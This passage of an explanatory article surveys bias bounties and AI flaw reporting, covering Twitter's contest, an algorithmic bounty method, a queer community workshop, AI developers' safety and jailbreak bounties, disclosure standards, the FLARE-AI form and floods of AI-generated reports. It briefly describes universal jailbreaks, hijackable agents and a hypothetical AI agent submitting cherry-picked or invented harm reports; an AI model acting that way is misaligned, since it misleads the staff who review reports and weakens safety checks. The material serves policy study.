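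This suggests that the task can exclude people even when the entry rules do not. The evidence is weak because a list of winners does not show who entered and lost, or who never tried. In Humane Intelligence's lists, six people or teams won prizes in more than one of the four sets, and one person won in three of them, which also suggests a small community of regulars.

### A bounty that updates the model automatically

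Twitter judged harms by hand, which takes a lot of work. *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) proposes having software check each submission and build the successful ones into the model. The method covers one kind of bias, in which a model makes more mistakes about a group of people than it needs to.

Suppose a bank uses a model to predict which borrowers will repay a loan. A participant submits a rule that picks out a group, such as self-employed people under 30, and a second model that makes better predictions for that group. The bank does not need to have thought of the group beforehand. The second model proves that improvement is possible. Without it, an organiser might pay for reports about cases that no model could handle well, such as blurry photographs in a face recognition system.

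The bank then tests the claim on held-out data, which are records it has kept back for checking. Let μ be the group's share of all borrowers, and Δ the fall in the group's error rate when the new model replaces the old one. The bank accepts the submission if

μ × Δ ≥ ε,

where ε is a threshold that the bank sets in advance. After that, borrowers in the group get the new model's prediction and everyone else still gets the old one's. Since nothing changes outside the group, μ × Δ is also the fall in the overall error rate.

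If a group makes up 10% of borrowers and its error rate falls from 30% to 20%, the overall error rate falls by 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, or one percentage point. If the model is wrong about 10% of the other borrowers, for example, the overall rate falls from 12% to 11%.

The number of updates is limited because an error rate cannot fall below zero. If the model starts at 12% and every accepted submission removes at least one percentage point, the bank can accept no more than 12. It can also cap its total spending at $12,000 by paying $1,000 per point of improvement.

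In practice the bank has only a sample of borrowers, so its measurements are uncertain. Globus-Harris and colleagues therefore accept a submission if its measured product is at least three-quarters of ε. With enough data, the measurement is very unlikely to be off by more than a quarter of ε, so the true product is almost certainly at least half of ε. This doubles the maximum number of updates in the example to 24. Participants learn only whether the software accepted their submission, which makes it harder to tune later submissions to the held-out data by trial and error.

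For 1,000 submissions, a one-point threshold and a 5% risk of failure, the paper's formula puts "enough data" at about 690 million records. The paper mentions a refinement that would cut this worst-case figure roughly tenfold. Halving the threshold would make it eight times larger, while allowing a million submissions instead of a thousand would add only about 65%.

Groups can overlap, so an update that helps one may harm another. For example, a new model for self-employed people might do worse for young borrowers whom an earlier update had helped. After each update, the software compares the current model with its earlier versions for every group it has already accepted. If an earlier version did clearly better for one of these groups, the software uses that version for the group's members again. Such repairs were common in the paper's tests on US census data.

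Groups that nobody has submitted yet have no such protection. In a test on Oregon incomes, the error rate for Native people, who made up 2.5% of the data, rose significantly after updates for young and middle-aged people.

### Small groups and missing data

Weighting by size puts small groups at a disadvantage. If the group in the bank example made up 1% of borrowers instead of 10%, the same improvement would lower the overall error rate by only 0.1 points. That would miss the one-point threshold and, at $1,000 a point, be worth $100. Even a perfect model for that group would lower the overall rate by only 0.3 points. Small groups also get less protection against later harm, because a group's error rate can rise by up to ε divided by its share of borrowers. That limit is ten points for a group of 10% and a hundred points, which is no protection, for a group of 1%.

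Costanza-Chock's objection to Twitter's rubric, that it steered researchers away from small groups, therefore also applies here. The authors chose the weighting because a sample contains few members of a small group, so an apparent improvement may be luck. The bank could lower the threshold but would then need far more data.

Globus-Harris and colleagues tried a simplified version in an undergraduate class at the University of Pennsylvania in spring 2022, with 83 students in 36 teams. The students worked on census data and could see their results on the held-out records throughout, so the trial lacked the safeguard against tuning to those records. Teams that combined their own exploration of the data with automated searches did better than teams that relied on algorithms alone.

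One of the most successful teams made 15 updates and reduced the overall error rate from 28.0% to 16.7%. Its first two updates, one for men and one for women, accounted for 97% of the improvement. Together they covered everyone in the data, so the team had in effect replaced a weak starting model. The last update covered 0.09% of the data. It cut that group's error rate from 56% to 32%, the largest drop for any group, but lowered the overall rate by only about 0.02 percentage points. The trial supports using people as well as automated searches, but the participants were students improving a model's accuracy, not people the model had harmed.

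The method also depends on the data the organiser already has. If a bank's few rural customers are unusually wealthy, its model may appear to work well for rural borrowers in general, and no submission tested on the bank's data could show otherwise. The bank may also lack information that would help predict whether recent immigrants will repay, such as their record of paying rent. This problem is easier to detect, because an error rate that stays high after many people have tried to lower it is a sign that the bank needs better data.

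Participants also have to supply working models, which would exclude most borrowers. The paper suggests an interface that could train the models from examples a participant picks. That would make entry easier but would not let a participant argue that the bank should stop using the system.

### Who should own a bounty

That argument came up at a 2022 workshop run by Queer in AI, an organisation of LGBTQ researchers. Some of the organisers had taken part in Twitter's contest and thought its rubric missed common harms to queer people. They asked people attending FAccT, an academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing, to design something better. *Bound by the Bounty* reports on the workshop.

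Nine teams of roughly three to five people took part in two three-hour sessions, six in person and three online. The in-person teams started from an AI system and listed ways it could harm queer people, while the online teams revised existing lists of harms. Both groups made similar criticisms, which the researchers sorted into four themes.

All nine teams discussed the first theme, harms to queer people. Many objected to systems that put people in fixed identity categories or cannot handle changes in identity. Six teams raised the risks of using these systems or joining a bounty. Reporting a harm could reveal that someone is gay or transgender, and searching for harms exposes participants to content that demeans people like them. One team wanted anonymous reports and a guide to protecting personal information.

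Five teams discussed the second theme, control. They asked who decides what is normal or fair, and one asked whether "an algorithmic / AI system" should be used at all. Three teams discussed accountability, including the conflict of interest when a company runs a bounty on its own system. Three also discussed the limits of bounties, such as the technical skill they require and disagreement over how serious a harm is.

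The authors conclude from this that bounties cannot be effective unless the affected communities own them. A community-owned bounty could still be a public contest with prizes, and companies could volunteer access and money, but the community would decide whether a bounty was appropriate for a given system. One team suggested that local youth centres look after the data while technology companies supply only the tools.

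The workshop alone is a narrow basis for such a strong conclusion. Only two teams discussed ownership and incentives in detail, and everyone there could attend an academic conference and had the technical knowledge to examine AI systems. But the organisers had asked for better ways to evaluate harms, so the teams that questioned ownership raised the issue themselves.

It also depends on what "effective" means. Twitter owned its contest, and entrants still found biases that its staff had missed. Ownership matters more in deciding what counts as a harm and whether to withdraw a system. But a community that runs a bounty without the company's cooperation would, like Penn State, be able to publish its findings but not fix the system.

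It would also need money. The authors expect that community organisers will often have to find their own funding and test closed systems whose owners may try to block them. They want to treat the work as mutual aid, sustained by its benefits to the community. This is in some tension with the Algorithmic Justice League's call for fair pay for such work.

### Why companies have held back

Kucenko and colleagues, who include one of the workshop's organisers, acknowledge that companies may see shared design as an extra burden when hardly any of them run bias bounties. They propose case studies in which companies and underrepresented users design a bounty together, to find ways of reconciling their interests. They add that the users should have real influence.

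The survey also lists other reasons companies may be reluctant to offer bounties, many of them from the AI scientist Lance Eliot. Companies may worry about bad publicity, the work of sorting false reports, and whether opening a bounty looks like admitting that a system is biased. Someone who finds a serious problem might threaten to expose it unless the company pays more, and a bigger reward may bring in more careless reports. The company also has to define bias precisely enough to guide participants without excluding harms it has not thought of. One of the workshop teams also cited legal risk as a reason for a company not to look for bias.

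The survey relied on public information, so it cannot show which of these reasons matters most to companies. Fear of exposure seems important, since Microsoft and Amazon sponsored a contest that used computer-generated faces, and Bugcrowd offers its clients privacy.

Making bounties more attractive to companies could make them less useful to the people harmed. Kucenko and colleagues point out that stricter entry requirements would reduce the number of poor reports but could exclude people who cannot code. A non-disclosure agreement would also reassure a company but would rule out the public disclosure that the 2022 report wanted to guarantee.

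## Paying for and reporting AI flaws beyond bias, 2023 to 2026

While companies held back from bias bounties, several AI developers started paying outsiders to find other flaws in their models. Brundage and colleagues had proposed bias and safety bounties together in 2020, but developers mainly adopted safety bounties.

### Safety bounties

In the first half of 2023, a researcher at the research organisation Rethink Priorities examined how safety bounties might work. The researcher interviewed staff at AI developers and at HackerOne, and considered all the design levers in Kenway and colleagues' report. But the researcher's purpose was to prevent catastrophes, such as a model helping someone make a dangerous pathogen, and the researcher thought bias bounties were less relevant to that.

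The researcher would prefer that an independent organisation or a government define dangerous capabilities in advance, then pay members of the public who show that a publicly available model has them. Few people would meet such precise criteria, so prizes could reach $1 million. The second choice is an open contest in which a developer's expert panel judges entries against broad criteria, with prizes of up to $10,000. The third is an invitation-only programme that gives trusted hunters extra access to a private system and pays up to $100,000.

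There was little earlier experience to draw on. In 2022 OpenAI had asked the public for feedback on problematic answers from ChatGPT. It received 1,500 entries and awarded 20 prizes of $500 in credits, or less than $7 per entry, far below the average in Twitter's contest. One person familiar with the contest thought the entries gave more examples of known problems but no valuable new insights. This person mostly blamed the contest's set-up and would in future ask each entrant for several examples of the same fault. Asking for several examples would also help with bias.

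The Rethink Priorities researcher doubted that safety bounties would remain worthwhile as models improved. Testers try to make a model do what its developer fears. Success with a weak model produces an alarming transcript, but a more capable model connected to the internet could do real damage, especially if amateurs work without professional teams' isolated test environments. Participants might also share what they learn. The researcher therefore recommended reviewing the danger every year, adjusting testers' access accordingly, and ending the bounties if the risk became too high.

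Alex Rice, HackerOne's chief technology officer, argued that it was better for well-meaning people to find dangerous capabilities first, because well-resourced criminals would find them anyway. That argument is strongest when a developer can repair the flaw quickly, which the researcher expected to be harder with AI than with ordinary software. Tests for bias carry much less of this risk, since no one loses a job when a model ranks invented applicants unfairly in a test.

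### What Anthropic, Google and OpenAI pay for

Anthropic's early safety bounties resembled the invitation-only design. In August 2024 the company offered up to $15,000 for new universal jailbreaks in high-risk areas such as chemical and biological weapons, and let participants test a safety system before its release. A universal jailbreak gets a model to ignore its safety rules across many different requests. In 2025 Anthropic raised the top reward to $25,000 for a similar test of its safeguards against weapons-related answers. In May 2026 it stopped taking new reports through its separate vulnerability disclosure programme and sent people to its main bug bounty, according to its HackerOne page.

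Google had already paid more than $430,000 for reports of AI flaws when it brought its rewards for them together in October 2025. The top reward was $20,000, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, and jailbreaks were out of scope. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we’re securing the AI frontier*, asked people to report "content-based safety concerns" through the feedback tool inside each product. They said the tool records the model version and the user's context, which staff need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model. This is a sensible way to collect evidence, but Google pays no bounty for biased answers reported through the tool.

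In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a public safety bounty. It runs alongside the company's security bounty, which had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities since April 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The new programme covers AI agents that an attacker can hijack or that take harmful actions, leaks of the company's proprietary information, and ways around account restrictions. To qualify, a hijacking must work at least half the time. The programme excludes jailbreaks, though OpenAI occasionally runs private bounties on specific risks, such as biological ones.

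OpenAI does not list bias among the flaws it pays for, but it may pay for unlisted flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A report showing that ChatGPT gave women worse career advice might meet the first condition. The second would be harder to meet, because the remedy could be to retrain the model.

As of the end of 2026, neither Google nor OpenAI advertises rewards for bias, and Anthropic's large safety rewards were for jailbreaks in a few dangerous fields. Most of these programmes pay for getting past a barrier, such as a safety rule or an account restriction. Getting a biased answer to an ordinary question doesn't require getting past a barrier, so bias is easy to leave out of a programme.

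### How other AI companies treat reports

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied 264 companies with substantial AI products, drawn from lists kept by the market research firm Gartner. They searched bounty platforms, the web and the companies' own sites for rules on reporting vulnerabilities. They found no reporting channel at 96 companies (36%). Another 40% ran bounty programmes, 16% accepted reports under a formal policy without paying, and the remaining 8% gave only a contact address or similar channel.

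Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The researchers counted how often these policies included or excluded particular types.

| Type of flaw | Times included | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (invented information) | 1 | 6 |

Companies readily accepted flaws that would count as security failures in any software. The most common reason for excluding other flaws, given by eight companies, was that nobody could demonstrate enough impact. Seven said the behaviour was normal for a language model, and five said testers could not reproduce it reliably. A bias report could be rejected for any of these reasons.

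Piao and colleagues also examined 320 incidents involving companies in their sample, from a public database of AI failures. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, yet only 5% of the companies accepted reports about such content. The database relies heavily on news coverage, so it probably overstates the share of newsworthy harms and misses security flaws that companies fixed quietly, but the gap is still large. The researchers recommended that companies at least track such problems and share data with outside researchers, but did not go as far as saying that companies should pay for these reports.

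There were a few exceptions. Skyscanner, a travel search company, gave testers an example query for "AI Bias Testing", and some companies changed their policies in 2024 to set reward rates for problems such as bias. These offers were part of general vulnerability programmes, so Kucenko and colleagues could easily have missed them when searching for bias bounties. Bias bounties may therefore be slightly more common than their survey suggests.

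### Deciding what counts as a flaw

Cattell and colleagues proposed a different standard, called "coordinated flaw disclosure", for deciding which reports a company should accept. They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated intent and scope. What counts as a flaw therefore depends on what the developer has said about its model, whereas the definition of a security vulnerability is roughly the same for every product.

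The developer writes an extended model card, which describes what the model is for, how well it should perform, and which known problems the developer does not expect to fix within a year. Someone who thinks the model falls short submits sample inputs and outputs, and the developer's staff check whether these contradict the card. If staff reject the report, the person who submitted it can appeal to an independent panel, which can look at confidential data that the developer would not show that person. After a report is accepted, software retests the samples on later versions of the model in case the problem returns.

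The panel would be particularly useful for reports of bias, because selective evidence can make a fair model look unfair. Suppose a developer promises in an image generator's card that women will make up 40% of the people it shows in each of 300 professions. A user submits 20 pictures of surgeons, of which only two show women. If the promise were true, a batch of 20 would include two women or fewer less than 0.4% of the time. But a user who tried all 300 professions could expect about one such batch by chance, and might submit only that one. The developer could reject the report on statistical grounds, and the panel could ask the developer for a larger, unselected sample to support the rejection.

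However, a developer can avoid many reports by promising very little. The tenant-screening company could state in its card that it counts every eviction case, and renters would have no broken promise to report. Cattell and colleagues partly address this with a "common use" clause. Once enough people use a general-purpose model for a task, the developer has to add that task to the card, even if it never intended that use. The developer would still have to agree to the clause and accept the panel's decisions.

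### Sending one report to several organisations

Someone who finds a flaw may not know which company is responsible. If a recruitment firm's chatbot runs on another developer's model, either company might have caused a bias in its answers, and each may have its own reporting form. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations, incident databases and others. Only three allowed anonymous reports, while nine allowed public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organisations. The forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields.

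The team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations in summer 2025 and built FLARE-AI, a shared, open-source form for reporting any kind of AI flaw. The form has only six compulsory fields and begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Because even possessing such material can be a crime, the software directs those reports to the proper authorities. For other flaws, the answers determine which further questions appear.

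The software then turns the answers into a file that other organisations' computers can read. The reporter can download it or choose recipients from a list of developers, security agencies and incident databases. If the reporter has named a model, the software suggests organisations that deal with it. It sends the report through the recipients' own systems or official email addresses, and by default keeps no copy. A person who found bias in the recruitment chatbot could tell the recruitment firm, the model's developer and a public database at once, provided that each was on the list.

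FLARE-AI lets finders avoid some limits of bounties. They can report a harm that the company excludes from its bounty, stay anonymous, and inform someone other than the company. But they do not get the payment or special access that a bounty can offer, and no recipient has to reply or fix the flaw.

Security researchers tried early versions of the form on real flaws they had found, and Longpre and colleagues then changed confusing terms and added missing "unknown" options. They have yet to measure whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs. The experts they consulted came mainly from universities, AI companies and organisations that handle reports, and none came from tenants' groups or trade unions. The "unknown" options should help renters who cannot name the model used to reject their application, but nobody has tested the form with such people.

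### Legal protection

A company can sue people who test its product without permission or close their accounts. Safe harbour proposals would prevent this when testers act in good faith. Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute published such a proposal in 2022 for research on online platforms. Cattell and colleagues wanted people who study AI flaws to have protection similar to what security researchers have, and Longpre and colleagues still described safe harbour as essential in 2026.

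For now, protection depends largely on what each company promises. Piao and colleagues found safe harbour clauses in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of the others. Across all 264 companies, including those with no policy, about one in five offered safe harbour. These promises usually cover only testing that follows a programme's rules, so someone looking for a bias that the rules exclude may get no protection. A company also cannot waive another company's right to sue. When OpenAI's testers examine connections between its agents and outside services, they must also follow those services' terms.

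HackerOne has separate entries for general safe harbour and AI research safe harbour. In May 2026, the page for Anthropic's old disclosure programme listed the general safe harbour but had nothing under the AI research entry.

### What larger rewards achieve

The best evidence on reward size comes from Google's security bounties. In July 2024 Google raised its top reward for flaws in its most important services from $31,337 to $101,010 and left rewards for the lowest tier unchanged. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025), by a team at Google Research, compared the number of confirmed vulnerabilities in the 18 months before the change and the six months after it, leaving out duplicates and invalid reports.

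Vulnerabilities from reports of exceptional quality rose from 1.5 to 4.7 a month, an increase of 211%, while the average payment for them rose by 157%. Dividing 211 by 157 gives an elasticity of 1.34, so each 10% increase in pay went with about 13% more of these vulnerabilities. For all vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, the elasticity was only 0.24. Their monthly total rose by about 37%, but stricter statistical tests could not show that the higher rewards had caused this. There was no significant change in two Google programmes that kept their rewards the same.

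The higher rewards attracted a small group of very productive newcomers, though not more newcomers overall, and experienced hunters found more of the most valuable flaws. Wang and colleagues suggest that professional hunters respond to higher pay, while people who come across a flaw in everyday use mainly need enough to make reporting it worthwhile.

Most people harmed by an algorithm belong to the second group. A payment should cover the hours they spend gathering evidence, but tripling it would probably attract few more of them. Larger rewards might attract professional auditors to look for algorithmic harms, if the organiser could say in advance which findings were worth the most. Google had a settled way of ranking its services. Some entries that Twitter's staff valued highly scored low on its rubric, and with a scale like that, a bigger prize fund could draw people towards the wrong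 harms.

### When reports become cheap to write

Wang and colleagues' main data end in December 2024, before AI tools made it easy to produce security reports in bulk. Suppose a company's staff can check 100 reports a week and receive exactly 100, of which 20 are valid. AI tools then increase the total to 1,000, of which 40 are valid. If staff still check 100, chosen at random, they will find about four valid reports, down from 20, even though outsiders have found twice as many real flaws.

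In March 2026, Google warned about a surge of AI-generated reports, some describing bugs that did not exist, according to Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*. In early October, it stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bounty. Google promised an update in the first quarter of 2027, and its other reward programmes remained open, according to Garland (2026), in *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*.

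In July, GitHub, which hosts software projects, split its bug bounty into public and private schemes (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Antipov (2026), on the Russian site SecurityLab, reported that rewards fell by half and that $30,000 payments were no longer open to everyone. The Internet Bug Bounty, which funds rewards for flaws in open-source software, paused its payments in 2026. HackerOne, quoted in Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*, said that more flaws were being found than projects could fix. One affected project, Node.js, continued to accept reports without paying for them.

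Better checking can reduce the load. In a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft, thousands of raw AI findings became 99 checked reports for six open-source projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). But harm reports are often harder to check than security reports. An AI agent could run the image generator thousands of times and submit only the most lopsided batches, all of them genuine. It could also invent a convincing story about a rejected rental application, which staff could not check without the landlord's records.

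The companies' responses would cause problems if applied to harm reports. Reserving the best rewards for selected hunters would disadvantage a renter with one case and no track record. Accepting reports without payment, as Node.js does, removes the motive to send them in bulk, but harmed people would then be doing the unpaid work that Kenway and colleagues criticised.

In May 2026 Google raised the top reward in its Android bug bounty to $1.5 million and cut payments for Chrome. *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* (Paganini, 2026) described this as a shift towards serious flaws that AI tools struggle to find. A harm bounty could similarly pay most for evidence that a language model cannot generate, such as a renter's rejection letter and the court record that the screening company matched to the wrong person. Staff would have to verify these documents, and renters would need a safe way to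 share them.
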